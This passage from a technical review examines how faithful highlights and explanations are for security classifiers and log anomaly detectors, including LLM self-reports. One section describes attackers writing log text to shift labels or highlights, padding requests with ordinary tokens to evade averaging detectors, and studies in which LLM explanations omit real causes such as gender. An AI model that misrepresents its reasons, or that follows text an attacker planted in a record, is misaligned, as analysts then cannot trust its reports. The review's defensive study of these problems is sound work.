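In one test, the researchers checked whether the event with the most attention was the root cause of the anomaly. On average, it was in 13.70% of cases, and the root cause was among the top five events in 41.13%. He and colleagues conclude that the detectors do not understand what causes the anomalies. But the test compares attention with the correct answer, so it does not measure faithfulness. A detector might identify a disk failure from the many error messages that follow it. Highlighting those messages would then be faithful, even though it missed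 the cause.

The other test is relevant to faithfulness. The researchers removed the event with the most attention and counted how often it had supported the detector's decision. It did so in 61.31% of cases on average, ranging from 40.42% for NeuralLog to 71.37% for LogRobust. The paper defines support as a rise in confidence after the removal, which seems to be a mistake. The researchers trained their own detector, FaithLog, to become less confident when the top event was removed. Its support rates were higher than those of the other detectors, which makes sense only if support means a fall in confidence.

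On that reading, attention often pointed to an event that contributed to the decision. The result is weak, though, because any fall in confidence counts, however small, and He and colleagues do not compare the top event with a random one. If removing a random event lowered confidence half the time, 61% would be a modest improvement and NeuralLog's 40% would be worse than chance. The results also varied with the data. NeuralLog's support rate was 66.44% on logs from BGL, another supercomputer.

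FaithLog reached 82.74% on Thunderbird and 88.58% on BGL. Its training rewarded almost exactly what the test measures, so showing that its attention is more faithful in general would require a separate test, such as keeping only the top events.

### Shortcuts in security classifiers

Attribution methods have been more useful for finding suspicious patterns in a classifier's behavior than for proving what drove a particular decision. *Using Explainability Methods to Uncover Shortcuts in Language Models* (Marmello, 2025) examined two classifiers built on RoBERTa, the type of encoder used in HTTP2vec. One sorted web requests by type of attack, and the other, used for comparison, identified programming languages.

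The attack classifier was trained on 601,518 private examples but did poorly on new data. Marmello tested it on 258 requests written by language models, with labels checked by hand. The classifier mislabelled one remote file inclusion request as directory traversal, an attempt to reach files outside the permitted folder. LIME and SHAP both highlighted the word `filename`. When Marmello deleted that word, the label changed to "Other". In another request, the label "code execution" depended almost entirely on `php`, although the presence of a PHP file does not indicate an attack.

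The deletion shows that `filename` was necessary for the first label in that request. It does not quite show that the word was a shortcut, because Marmello could not check how often it appeared with directory traversal in the private training data. Deleting a parameter name also breaks the request, whereas renaming it to something like `document` would keep the request intact and test whether the classifier depended on that word.

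When LIME's results were averaged over all the test requests, some of the strongest words were reasonable, such as `alert` for attacks that run code in a visitor's browser. But the top word for remote file inclusion was `hacker`. Real attackers have little reason to include that word, so it may reflect how language models represent an attack. The classifier also put 96% of the requests into five of its many categories, so the highlights for the other categories had very few predictions to explain.

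A few chosen examples can mislead, as tests of the programming-language classifier show. Across 360 ordinary samples, most of the highest-scoring words were names that appeared in only a few programs, and keywords were much less prominent. But when Marmello wrote a Python function with a variable called `end`, a keyword in Ruby, both methods highlighted it as evidence for Ruby, which suggested that the classifier relied on keywords.

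Marmello also included a random baseline, which the Modbus study lacks. He trained sparse autoencoders, networks that split a classifier's internal values into separate features, and deleted up to 50 tokens associated with a chosen feature. This affected the labels more than deleting random tokens did. For the attack classifier, however, random deletions moved many requests out of the "information disclosure" category, so without the baseline, almost any highlight for that label could have looked faithful.

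Warnecke and colleagues found suspicious features in all four security systems they examined. The PDF detector gave weight to the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document, which has no obvious connection to malware. It also relied heavily on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a reasonable warning sign, but an attacker could avoid or disguise it. The vulnerability detector highlighted many semicolons and brackets, which may mean it had learned quirks of the training data.

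Large language models can have the same problem after fine-tuning. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied SHAP to a phishing detector based on Google's Gemma. This was the best model in the study, but SHAP suggested that it used a simple, brittle rule. One of the examples was a professional newsletter that it misclassified.

A highlight on an odd token is best treated as a reason to investigate. Gniewkowski and colleagues could confirm their suspicion about the `Accept` headers by looking at the data, and the highlights in X-WAD helped expose mislabelled requests. If the training data is private, a tester can replace the suspicious token with a harmless equivalent in many records and count how often the model's decision changes.

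### When an attacker writes part of the record

The sender of a web request chooses its path, parameters and User-Agent, and the server may copy all of them into the log. A failed login can also record whatever username the visitor typed. An attacker therefore controls some of the text that the classifier reads, and may be able to influence both the label and the highlight. For instance, a conspicuous but unimportant string could shift the highlight away from the part of the request that does the damage. If the classifier is a language model that follows instructions, text in the record might also affect how it describes its evidence.

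El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested a related risk on network traffic. They altered traffic features to fool a classifier, then repaired them to follow the protocol rules. At a moderate attack strength, 51.5% of the repaired attacks still fooled the classifier. The attributions also changed, although the attacks had not targeted them. For the most stable attribution method, the similarity between the original and new attributions averaged 0.452 across attack strengths, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

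Attackers can also manipulate highlights deliberately. Warnecke and colleagues describe methods that change an explanation while keeping the label, or change the label while keeping the explanation, and conclude that none of the six attribution methods is robust. Many of these attacks need access to the network's internal values, and researchers developed them mainly for images, where tiny changes are invisible. But changing an app or a piece of code can stop it from working. An attacker can change a User-Agent header more freely, because it can contain almost any text without affecting the rest of the attack.

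The six-field format in the Modbus study gives an attacker much less control over the input to GPT-4o. An attacker can choose a message's function code and timing but cannot insert a sentence into the input. However, the format also omits the values being written to the equipment, which may be what makes a command dangerous.

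## How do self-reported highlights compare with attribution on ordinary text classifiers?

The Modbus study tested the fields GPT-4o reported as evidence but did not compare them with the output of an attribution method. Researchers have made such comparisons on ordinary text, mostly film reviews and news articles. Their results conflict, partly because the texts differ and partly because some tests favoured one kind of highlight.

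### Early tests

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to label 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and to give every word an importance score from −1 to 1. They requested the scores before the label in one version of the prompt and after it in another. They compared these scores with those from LIME and from removing one word at a time. They could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence figure it wrote.

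| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness, scores first | Sufficiency gap, scores first | Comprehensiveness, label first | Sufficiency gap, label first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word removal | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT did about as well as LIME, with much less computation. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies of each sentence, which took about 20 minutes, while ChatGPT wrote its scores along with the label. With only 100 sentences, differences of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

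The methods scored alike but often disagreed about which words mattered. This could happen if several words in a sentence were each enough to support the prediction, but more likely the test was too coarse to distinguish the methods. ChatGPT gave round confidence figures that often stayed the same when the text changed. When it gave importance scores first, removing a single word left the confidence figure unchanged for 83% of words. Its confidence for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" was 0.90, and it was still 0.80 after four removals left only "One of the, movies". The importance scores were round too. When they came first, an average sentence had 18 words but fewer than three distinct scores, so Huang and colleagues had to break many ties at random.

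When the prompt included worked examples with precise numbers, meant to elicit finer scores, ChatGPT copied some of the numbers. For instance, it gave the word "great" 0.825 in a new review, the same score the word had in an example. Worked examples in a security prompt might similarly lead a model to cite `passwd` because an example did.

Asking for the scores also made ChatGPT less accurate. It labelled 92% of the sentences correctly when it gave only a label, 88% when it added scores afterwards and 85% when it wrote the scores first.

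The redaction test that Madsen and colleagues published in 2024 works without confidence figures. Its results varied widely by model and task. The largest Llama 2 model could list the words its answers depended on for short artificial stories and for pairs of sentences, but not for film reviews. On film reviews, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did far better than any other at listing the words, while Falcon 40B did best when the models redacted the text themselves. The researchers did not run an attribution method on the same texts, so the results do not show which kind of highlight is better.

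They also point out that a model may not need insight into its own workings to give a faithful explanation, which matters for interpreting all of these studies. If it classifies a text and explains the label much as a person would, the explanation will usually match the decision. This would no longer hold when the model classifies a text in a way that no person would.

Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis (2024), in *Local Explanations and Self-Explanations for Assessing Faithfulness in black-box LLMs*, compared self-reported keywords with the results of removing text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a short line of reasoning, copied out keywords and answered a question. The researchers then cut the passage into thirds to find which third was enough for a correct answer. Within that third, they blanked out one fifth of the words at a time to find which groups of words were needed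 for the answer. They used only questions GPT-4o had failed to answer without the passage, a sensible way to keep background knowledge from affecting the results.

On the 62 questions where this procedure worked for both models, the keywords scored 0.653 out of 1 for GPT-3.5 and 0.691 for GPT-4o. These preliminary scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the score requires only that one keyword falls in the sufficient third. GPT-3.5 could have reached 0.653 even if its keywords had missed more than two-thirds of the necessary word groups.

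### Agreement with human highlights

Brandl and Eberle (2024) made a more detailed comparison in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, since revised to include newer models. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral. The models judged film reviews, looked for signs of forced labour in news articles and checked claims about climate change against five statements from Wikipedia.

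For the reviews and articles, the model chose a label first. If the label was correct, Brandl and Eberle prompted the model again for the words or passages that supported it. For the climate claims, the model marked the evidence first and then judged the claim. People had marked the same texts, and Brandl and Eberle used Cohen's kappa to measure the overlap between the model's highlights and the human ones. A kappa of 0 means two highlights agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they are identical.

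| Text | Average length in tokens | Agreement between model and people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews in English, Danish and Italian | about 20 | mostly 0.4–0.6, but 0.31–0.33 in three Danish and Italian cases |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
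| News articles: physical and sexual violence | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| Climate claims with evidence | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

The lengths given for the news articles are averaged over the whole collection. Length isn't the only factor, since agreement was as poor on the climate evidence as on the hardest articles, which are several times as long. Clear keywords also seem to help. Overtime and violence have obvious ones, such as "hours" and "sexual", while abuse of vulnerability can take many forms.

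The low figures for the climate claims are partly due to the task. The three people who marked the evidence agreed with one another at an average kappa of only 0.36, so Gemma's 0.24 is not as bad as it looks. For example, one claim was that the polar bear population "has been growing", with no period or place given, and some of the evidence referred only to bears.

All of these figures measure plausibility, and they don't track accuracy very closely. Gemma was one of the two models that agreed most with people on the news articles, but it had the lowest average F1 score on that task, at 0.52.

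### Which highlights lowered the score fastest?

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked highlighted tokens step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They tested the film reviews and news articles but left out the climate claims because there is no established way to apply gradient-based methods to a set of separate statements. They compared the model's own highlights with those from people, LRP and gradient times input.

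Masking the self-reported tokens lowered the score fastest, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. LRP did better than gradient times input but was slower than the self-reports to identify the most important tokens. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations can identify faithful sets of tokens and do so better than the attribution methods.

The comparison with attribution favored self-reported highlights, however. These highlights are unranked sets of words, so the researchers tried masking the candidates and started with the ones that lowered the score most. The test measured this same drop in score. LRP and gradient times input ranked the tokens without using any of these drops.

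Suppose a model reports ten words and only one of them affects the label. The method used here masks that word first, so the score falls immediately. Masking in random order would reach that word fifth or sixth on average, so the same highlight would look much less faithful.

When Brandl and Eberle masked the self-reported tokens in random order, the effect was weaker. But random order instead puts the self-reported words at a disadvantage, because they have no ranking while the attribution methods keep theirs. A fairer test would mask a whole self-reported highlight at once and compare the effect with that of masking the same number of top-ranked tokens from LRP. Another option is to reorder the LRP tokens by score drop as well.

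The comparison with people is fairer, because Brandl and Eberle ordered the human highlights in the same way. Overall, the self-reported tokens did at least as well as the human ones, which is reasonable evidence that the models' highlights contained words that influenced the label. The models may have had some advantage if they marked more text, because the search for large drops would then have covered more tokens.

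The ordering could also explain why the score on the news articles fell sharply and then partly recovered as the researchers masked more tokens. They suggest that removing an influential phrase changes the meaning of the remaining evidence. But they masked the words whose removal lowers the score least, or even raises it, last, so the score would probably recover somewhat in any text with evidence on both sides.

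The attribution method also matters. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) compared methods on text classification. SHAP and a related Shapley method performed consistently well, followed by gradient-based methods, and attention alone was clearly weaker. Brandl and Eberle used only gradient-based methods, so their results do not show that self-reported highlights would beat SHAP.

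### Formatting tokens

The attribution methods often highlighted things that no person would choose. Some of the highest scores went to the special marker that opens the model's input. Others went to news agencies such as Reuters, the word "Copyright", the beginning of a web address and a photographer's name. Brandl and Eberle counted how much of each highlight consisted of formatting, using the top 5% of tokens from the articles on vulnerability and on violence:

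| Model | Human highlights | Self-reported highlights | LRP highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 2% | 1–2% | 6–7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3% | 3% | 17% |
| Qwen3 | 2–3% | 2–3% | 17% |
| Mistral | 2% | 2–3% | 32–33% |

Brandl and Eberle note that a model needs the opening marker for its internal processing, so LRP's high score for it may be faithful. But the marker is the same for every text, so it can't explain why one article received a different label from another. An analyst couldn't use it to find out what was unusual about a record.

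An agency name is different because it varies between articles, so a model could use it as a shortcut, for example by associating one agency with reports of abuse. Nobody had fine-tuned these models on the articles, which makes that less likely but doesn't rule it out. Replacing only the agency names in many articles would show whether they affected the label.

The self-reported highlights contained about as little formatting as the human ones. This makes them easier to read, but it may also hide what influenced the label, because a model that has learned from human explanations will tend to highlight the sort of evidence that people mention, even if something else influenced its decision.

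### Comparing the causes of an answer with the causes of its explanation

The phishing study compared SHAP values for a model's label with those for its explanation, a kind of test that Parcalabescu and Frank had developed. Admoni, Amir and colleagues applied the idea on a much larger scale in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), using attribution methods that require less computation. They collected more than 85,000 multiple-choice answers and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models.

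Self-reported highlights usually matched attribution scores only modestly. For Llama 3.1 8B on a set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a form of integrated gradients. This difference comes largely from the choice of attribution method, so neither number is a general measure of the model's faithfulness.

Admoni and colleagues also checked whether LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same explanations highest. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, which were ranked by how well they matched each method's attributions. The two methods had the same top explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random choices among five explanations would produce the same figures, although the researchers describe the agreement as moderate.

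Training the models to write better-matching explanations improved the match mostly under the attribution method used in training. The average LIME correlation on the commonsense questions rose from 0.18 to 0.21, but explanations trained to match under LIME did not generally match better under the other methods. A company that trained a log classifier this way could truthfully report an improvement that disappeared under a different attribution method.

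Like the phishing study, the test is a limited guide to highlights, because an explanation may not name the words that influenced it. Admoni and colleagues also ignored punctuation and formatting when they compared the scores, so they could not have found the pattern that Brandl and Eberle did.

### Stated reasons and SHAP in credit scoring

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used data that look more like a structured log. Each loan application was a list of 21 named fields, such as annual income and interest rate, each with a number or category. Three open models estimated the probability that the borrower would repay. The researchers computed SHAP values for 250 loans, running the model about 440 times per loan.

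To get the models' stated reasons, the researchers asked each one whether a field such as the debt-to-income ratio would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. The abstract reports that the models' explanations often failed to match SHAP, but the detailed comparison in the paper shows less disagreement. It covers only the debt-to-income ratio and the credit grade, and has one clear mismatch among the six combinations of field and model. Gemma 2's answer was that a higher debt ratio counts against repayment, but its SHAP values for the ratio became positive when the ratio was high.

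The mismatch may be real, but it could also come from inaccurate SHAP estimates. To save time, AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the fields for each loan, which can make the estimates noisy.

The bigger problem is that the question given to the models named a field but not its value or the rest of the application, so they had no decision to explain. Anyone who knows a little about lending can answer that more debt makes repayment less likely. A security model would similarly describe failed logins as suspicious, whether or not they had affected its label for a particular entry. The models also wrote an explanation for each loan, but the paper does not compare these explanations with the SHAP values in detail.

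### Testing whole concepts

Some influences are hard to capture with a few highlighted words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) tested whole concepts instead in *Walk the Talk?*, which is not the log study of almost the same name. They used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question, such as a person's age or gender, and to write new versions of the question that removed or changed one concept. They then compared how much each change affected the answers with how often the explanations cited that concept.

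In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left their other qualities in place, it still picked the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality but never gender. Highlighting the words about skills would have looked sensible but left out gender, one of the main causes.

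The researchers ran the test on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams. They scored faithfulness as the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it:

| Model | Social bias questions (90% interval) | Medical questions (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42–1.00) | 0.50 (0.18–0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24–0.86) | 0.34 (0.05–0.65) |
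| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28–0.91) | 0.30 (0.01–0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to conclude that GPT-3.5 was the most faithful. The individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited the patient's vital signs, which had less than a quarter as much effect.

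Matton and colleagues' results show that a self-report can leave out something important even when every word it cites is in the text. A test that only removes the reported words may not detect the omission, because those words could matter too. The study did not compare the explanations with an attribution method, so it doesn't show that attribution would have found the missing concepts.

### Why the results conflict

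Studies disagree partly about which kind of self-explanation works best. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They found that quoted evidence could match human judgement without fully following the model's decision, and that asking for a counterfactual edit could give more faithful results. This fits Madsen and colleagues' results for Llama 2 on film reviews, but in the Modbus study, removing the cited fields changed far more labels than applying the proposed edits.

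The amount of editing may explain the difference. GPT-4o could propose only one change to each Modbus message, while Llama 2 could replace every negative word in a review.

The effect of model size is similarly unclear. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on sentiment and sentence-pair tasks. Larger models were much better at editing a text to change their own label. But in Matton and colleagues' tests, the newer models did not score higher than GPT-3.5. The tasks differ because an edit only has to change the label, while a complete explanation has to include every major cause.

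The studies also removed information in different ways. Huang and colleagues deleted words, Brandl and Eberle masked them, and Madsen and colleagues redacted them, so the same highlight could pass one test and fail another. For example, ChatGPT may have inferred some of the deleted words and responded as if they were still there.

Madsen and colleagues, Brandl and Eberle, and Fragkathoulas and Chlapanis all discarded the texts that a model got wrong, so their tests left out the equivalent of false alarms. Admoni and colleagues compared right and wrong answers and found almost no difference in how well the explanations matched them. That is mildly reassuring, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a wrong answer to one of those is not much like a false alarm.

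The studies do not show that either kind of highlight is generally more faithful. Self-reported highlights did well when a text was short and had clear keywords, and they did about as well as LIME in the only direct comparison of the two. The main evidence that they are better than attribution comes from Brandl and Eberle's test, in which the ordering favoured them.

### What might carry over to logs

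None of these studies used logs, so applying their results to logs is an inference. A single log entry or web request is usually closer in length to a film review than to a news article, and many attacks contain obvious strings. A model asked to explain why it flagged `../../etc/passwd` will probably quote that string, and an expert would probably agree. The high flip rate for critical Modbus messages is consistent with this, although the prompt specified which fields GPT-4o should look for. Self-reported highlights may do worse on a long sequence of events in which no single entry looks suspicious.

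Logs differ from reviews most in their formatting. In the failed-login entry shown earlier, more than half of the characters belong to the date, identifiers, address and port number. People skip most of this when they explain an alert, and a language model may do the same. But a classifier can learn from it, as HTTP2vec may have done with line endings and `Accept` headers. A self-reported highlight would probably leave out such details because they don't seem like evidence of an attack. Attribution seems better for finding these shortcuts, even if its highlights are harder to read.

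Filtering out formatting to make the attribution easier to read would be risky. A semicolon or a slash rarely matters in a news article, but in a web request `../` may be the attack itself, as may a quotation mark that breaks out of a database query. A safer display omits the system prompt and the opening marker but keeps every character of the record.

Highlights are also harder to interpret when the tokens are numbers. A log entry for the nightly backup would show its size and hour only as a byte count and a timestamp, and highlighting those digits would not reveal whether the late hour mattered. Matton and colleagues' approach would work better, because a tester could move the timestamp to midday, keep the rest of the record the same and see whether the label changes.

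Self-reported and attribution highlights could be compared directly on logs without much difficulty. For each record, the tester would obtain one highlight of each kind for the same classifier, both of the same length, and remove each highlight as a whole, with the same controls as in any other removal test. Training a copy of the classifier on data with a planted formatting cue, such as an unusual line ending on every malicious request, would also help. If the copy relies on the cue but its self-reported highlights contain only the attack string, they omit a known cause of its decisions.

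## Can a detector be built so that the highlight is part of the decision?

A highlight that comes from the model's own report or from an attribution method is separate from the calculation that produces the label, so a tester has to check whether the two agree. Some researchers instead build detectors that compute the label from the highlighted quantities. This makes part of the explanation correct by construction, but each of these designs also contains a step that the highlight doesn't explain.

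### Adding up surprisal

X-WAD, the web request detector that learns only from normal traffic, has the simplest arithmetic. The surprisal of token *i* is

ℓᵢ = −ln P(token *i* | its context)

and the score of a request with N tokens is the average

S = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

so each token contributes exactly ℓᵢ/N. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin set the threshold for an alarm at half a standard deviation above the mean score of normal requests.

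Suppose that the invented web request has ten tokens, counting the path and the scanner name as one each, and that the threshold is 0.5:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Contribution to the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `../../etc/passwd` | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.69 | 56% |
| `sqlmap` | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.46 | 37% |
| Eight ordinary tokens | 0.9 each | 0.11 each | 0.08 in total | 7% |
| Whole request | | | 1.24 | 100% |

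Both strings get credit, and nobody has to choose a filler for missing tokens. The explanation needs no extra runs because the detector already computes the surprisals. SmolLM2, which reads from left to right, produces all of them in one run. ModernBERT uses the text on both sides of a token, so the software has to hide each token before the model predicts it. It hides every fifth token in each run, so covering them all takes five runs.

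X-WAD's numbers are exact, but its colours are less so because they show each token's probability, while the score adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. A token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes twice as much to the score as one with a probability of 0.01, but the two would look almost the same on a linear colour scale from 0 to 1.

A token's contribution to the score also differs from the effect of deleting it, because deletion changes the context in which the model predicts the other tokens. More importantly, surprisal shows which tokens produce the score, but not why the model gave them a low probability. When X-WAD highlighted a path in the Referer header, the path might have been improbable anywhere, or only in that header. The most telling part of an attack may even get little highlighting. For example, a model's earlier training on general text may make `passwd` easy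 to predict after `../../etc/`.

Averaging could also let attackers hide suspicious strings by adding ordinary tokens. If the sender of the invented request adds 20 tokens that the model assigns a probability of 0.9 each, the score falls to 0.48 and the request passes, although the two suspicious strings are as surprising as before. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin did not test this kind of padding.

### Attack strings that X-WAD left uncoloured

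The highlights were most useful on attacks the detector missed. After training on the original SR-BH2020 dataset, ModernBERT missed 23.96% of attacks and SmolLM2 missed 14.82%. The models might have missed these attacks because ordinary text diluted the effect of the attack strings, or because they predicted those strings too well. In the request containing `%7C%7Ccat+%2Fetc%2Fpasswd`, the string had almost no colour, so the models had evidently learned to predict it.

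Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin searched the data and found the same kind of string in many requests labelled normal. They collected patterns from other missed attacks and relabelled the normal requests that contained them, about 13.8% of the dataset. That is roughly 125,000 requests, or nearly a quarter of those originally labelled normal. The researchers checked only some of them by hand and accept that a few harmless requests may now count as attacks. They then retrained both models:

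| Model | Missed attacks, before | Missed attacks, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 23.96% | 3.02% | 1.68% | 2.29% |
| SmolLM2 | 14.82% | 2.12% | 5.05% | 1.10% |

The columns come from different tests because relabelling also changed the test labels. The test set includes every attack, so the relabelled requests moved into it, but this cannot explain most of the improvement. ModernBERT missed about 15,300 of the roughly 508,000 attacks in the new test. Even if all the missed attacks were among the 382,620 original ones, ModernBERT would have missed only 4% of the originals. The same calculation gives at most 2.8% for SmolLM2.

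A more serious limitation is that the researchers found the patterns by studying missed attacks in the test set. The retrained models no longer have those blind spots, but the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle new kinds of attack.

After retraining, SmolLM2 highlighted the whole `cat` string and some harmless tokens. ModernBERT highlighted fewer harmless tokens but only part of the `cat` string. Although each highlight exactly reflected its own model's decision, neither reliably shows where an attack begins and ends.

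### NLLog: exact values for numbers, approximate ones for sentences

Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *NLLog*, explain decisions about sessions, which are groups of log lines that belong together. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Replace the variable parts of each line, such as addresses and block numbers, with placeholders. What remains is a template.
2. Use fixed rules to rewrite the template as a sentence that states who did what and how severe it was. A terse kernel message becomes "Kernel runtime system encountered a panic and halted execution (fatal)."
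3. Convert each sentence into 384 numbers with a small language model, then average the numbers over the session, giving more weight to sentences with rare words.
4. Classify the averages with a set of decision trees.

Decision trees allow software to compute exact SHAP values quickly. But these values belong to the 384 averages, which mean nothing to an analyst, so NLLog has to divide the credit among the sentences. Let φₖ be the SHAP value of average *k*, uₖ its size and cᵢₖ the amount that sentence *i* contributed to it. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the sentence's score is

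ψᵢ = Σₖ (cᵢₖ / uₖ) × φₖ

The sentence scores add up to almost the right total, but they are not Shapley values, and Ndichu and colleagues use them only for ranking. Removing a sentence changes all 384 averages at once, and the trees' output may not change in proportion. The division can also give extreme results when contributions nearly cancel. If two sentences contribute 0.51 and −0.50 to an average of 0.01, the first gets 51 times the credit for that average and the second gets −50 times that credit.

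The same sentence can also push one session toward an alarm and another away from it. In one anomalous session from a distributed file system (HDFS), the highest-scoring sentence (+2.12) reported that a block had been added to a list of invalid blocks. The same wording scored −0.07 in a normal session. An analyst can see that the scores differ, but not why.

Ndichu and colleagues tested the ranking on sessions that the detector had correctly flagged. Removing the top-ranked sentences lowered the anomaly probability by an average of 0.547 on logs from the BGL supercomputer and by almost exactly 1 on HDFS. They also tested inserting sentences. A single top-ranked sentence had a larger effect than a random one, by 0.072 on HDFS and 0.029 on BGL. Neither gap is likely to be due to chance, but both are small, so one highlighted sentence probably gives only a small part of the reason for the detector's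 decision.

The random baseline makes this better evidence than the Modbus study's removal test, but it covers mostly system faults and leaves out false alarms. The researchers also ran NLLog on a set of intrusion alerts but have not yet tested whether its highlights are faithful there.

NLLog averages its evidence as X-WAD does. Ndichu and colleagues did test padding, by adding harmless sentences to anomalous sessions. At 50% padding, the share of anomalies detected fell from 100% to 93.5% on HDFS and stayed above 92% on BGL.

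For BGL, Ndichu and colleagues also checked whether the 15 top-ranked lines included at least one that the dataset labels anomalous. This was the case in 100% of sessions without padding and 90% with 25% or 50% padding. The top line was never one of the labelled lines, and the first labelled line typically ranked eighth or ninth. They attribute this to anomalies that spread over many related lines. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which suggests a small sample. There is also no random baseline, and since each BGL session has only 100 lines, 15 random ones might often include a labelled line too.

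### LogSemFuse: patterns and rules that fired

Jabri, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LogSemFuse*, combine four yes/no signals about each session instead of dividing up a score:

- the verdict of an existing anomaly detector
- short patterns of one to three consecutive events that were more common in anomalous training sessions than in normal ones
- rules that GPT-4o mini proposed after reading groups of similar anomalous sessions, for example that an event occurs at least a certain number of times or that an expected event is missing
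- GPT-4o mini's own judgement of the session

The patterns and rules run as ordinary code, so the system can identify exactly which condition each session met. It raises an alarm when any signal fires, when all four fire, or when a set number fire, depending on which option worked best on validation data. The explanation lists the patterns and rules that fired and adds a rationale from GPT-4o mini.

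A fired rule's role in an alarm depends on how the system combines the signals. If any one signal is enough, the rule was sufficient for the alarm, but it was not necessary if another signal also fired, as with the two strings in the invented request. If all four signals have to fire, the rule was necessary but not sufficient. A display that lists only the fired rules does not distinguish these cases, so it should also state the condition for an alarm and show all four signals.

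Routine events can lower a session's average score, but they don't affect whether a rule matches. In one session of 49 events, five messages reported failures in a job-scheduling program. The existing detector gave the session an average score of 0.48, below its threshold of 0.55. LogSemFuse caught the session because a rule matched the repeated failure message.

The existing detector's verdict and GPT-4o mini's both remain unexplained. Only GPT-4o mini's yes/no answer and confidence figure can affect the label. Its description of what it expected and observed, like any self-report, may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

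Jabri and colleagues removed each signal to measure how much it mattered. Without GPT-4o mini's judgement, F1 scores did not change on BGL and fell by at most 0.02 on HDFS, although one score fell from 0.99 to 0.90 on logs from the Liberty supercomputer. Removing the short patterns sometimes lowered F1 much more, for example from 0.99 to 0.36 on HDFS with the detector LogBERT. GPT-4o mini's judgement, the most readable part of the explanation, therefore tended to influence the labels least.

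### MARS: a fixed formula for a model's claims

Choi (2026), in *MARS*, makes a language model's own statements the input to the decision. MARS examines program files, not logs. The model reads evidence about a file, such as the system functions it uses and the text inside it, and writes a list of claims. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. A fixed formula then computes the score:

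S = Σ weight(category) × multiplier(severity)

The weights include 2.2 for suspicious use of system functions, 2.0 for signs that the program arranges to restart with the computer, and −1.5 for signs that it is legitimate. The multipliers run from 0.55 to 1.5. For the model GLM-5.2, a score below 3.025 means "benign" and one of 6.05 or more means "malicious", with "suspicious" in between. An invented file might produce these claims:

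| Claim | Severity | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses functions that can inject code into other programs | 4 | 2.2 × 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Adds itself to the list of startup programs | 3 | 2.0 × 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Has a trusted signature | 3 | −1.5 × 1.0 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 3.25 |

The label is "suspicious", and anyone can work out that it would be "benign" without the startup claim. Choi recomputed 9,456 stored labels from their claims and reproduced every one, including 2,366 from two models that their provider had since withdrawn. Labels can't be recomputed this way from ordinary self-reported highlights, because the highlighted text need not have any effect on the label.

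However, the guarantee covers only the step from the claims to the label. If the model had given the startup claim a severity of 2 instead of 3, the total would have been 2.75 and the label "benign", and the formula does not show why the model chose 3. The claims may also be false, and Choi did not have experts check them.

The fixed formula did not make the results stable either. Choi ran three models ten times on the same Windows and Linux files. In all six combinations of model and file type, the decision whether to raise an alert was more consistent when the model gave the label directly. When Choi removed fields containing indicators such as web addresses from the evidence, the share of malicious files that raised an alert fell by 29.2 percentage points with claims and 10.0 with direct labels.

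### Selecting tokens before classifying

Another design restricts what the classifier can read. A selector chooses some of the tokens, and a separate classifier assigns the label from those alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces the idea to a 2016 model. In the notation of *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), the selector produces a list *M* of zeros and ones, one for each token of the text *X*, and the classifier *p* receives only *M* ⊙ *X*, the tokens marked 1. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average error

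L(*p*(*M* ⊙ *X*), *Y*)

where *Y* is the true label. Researchers usually add penalties for long or scattered selections.

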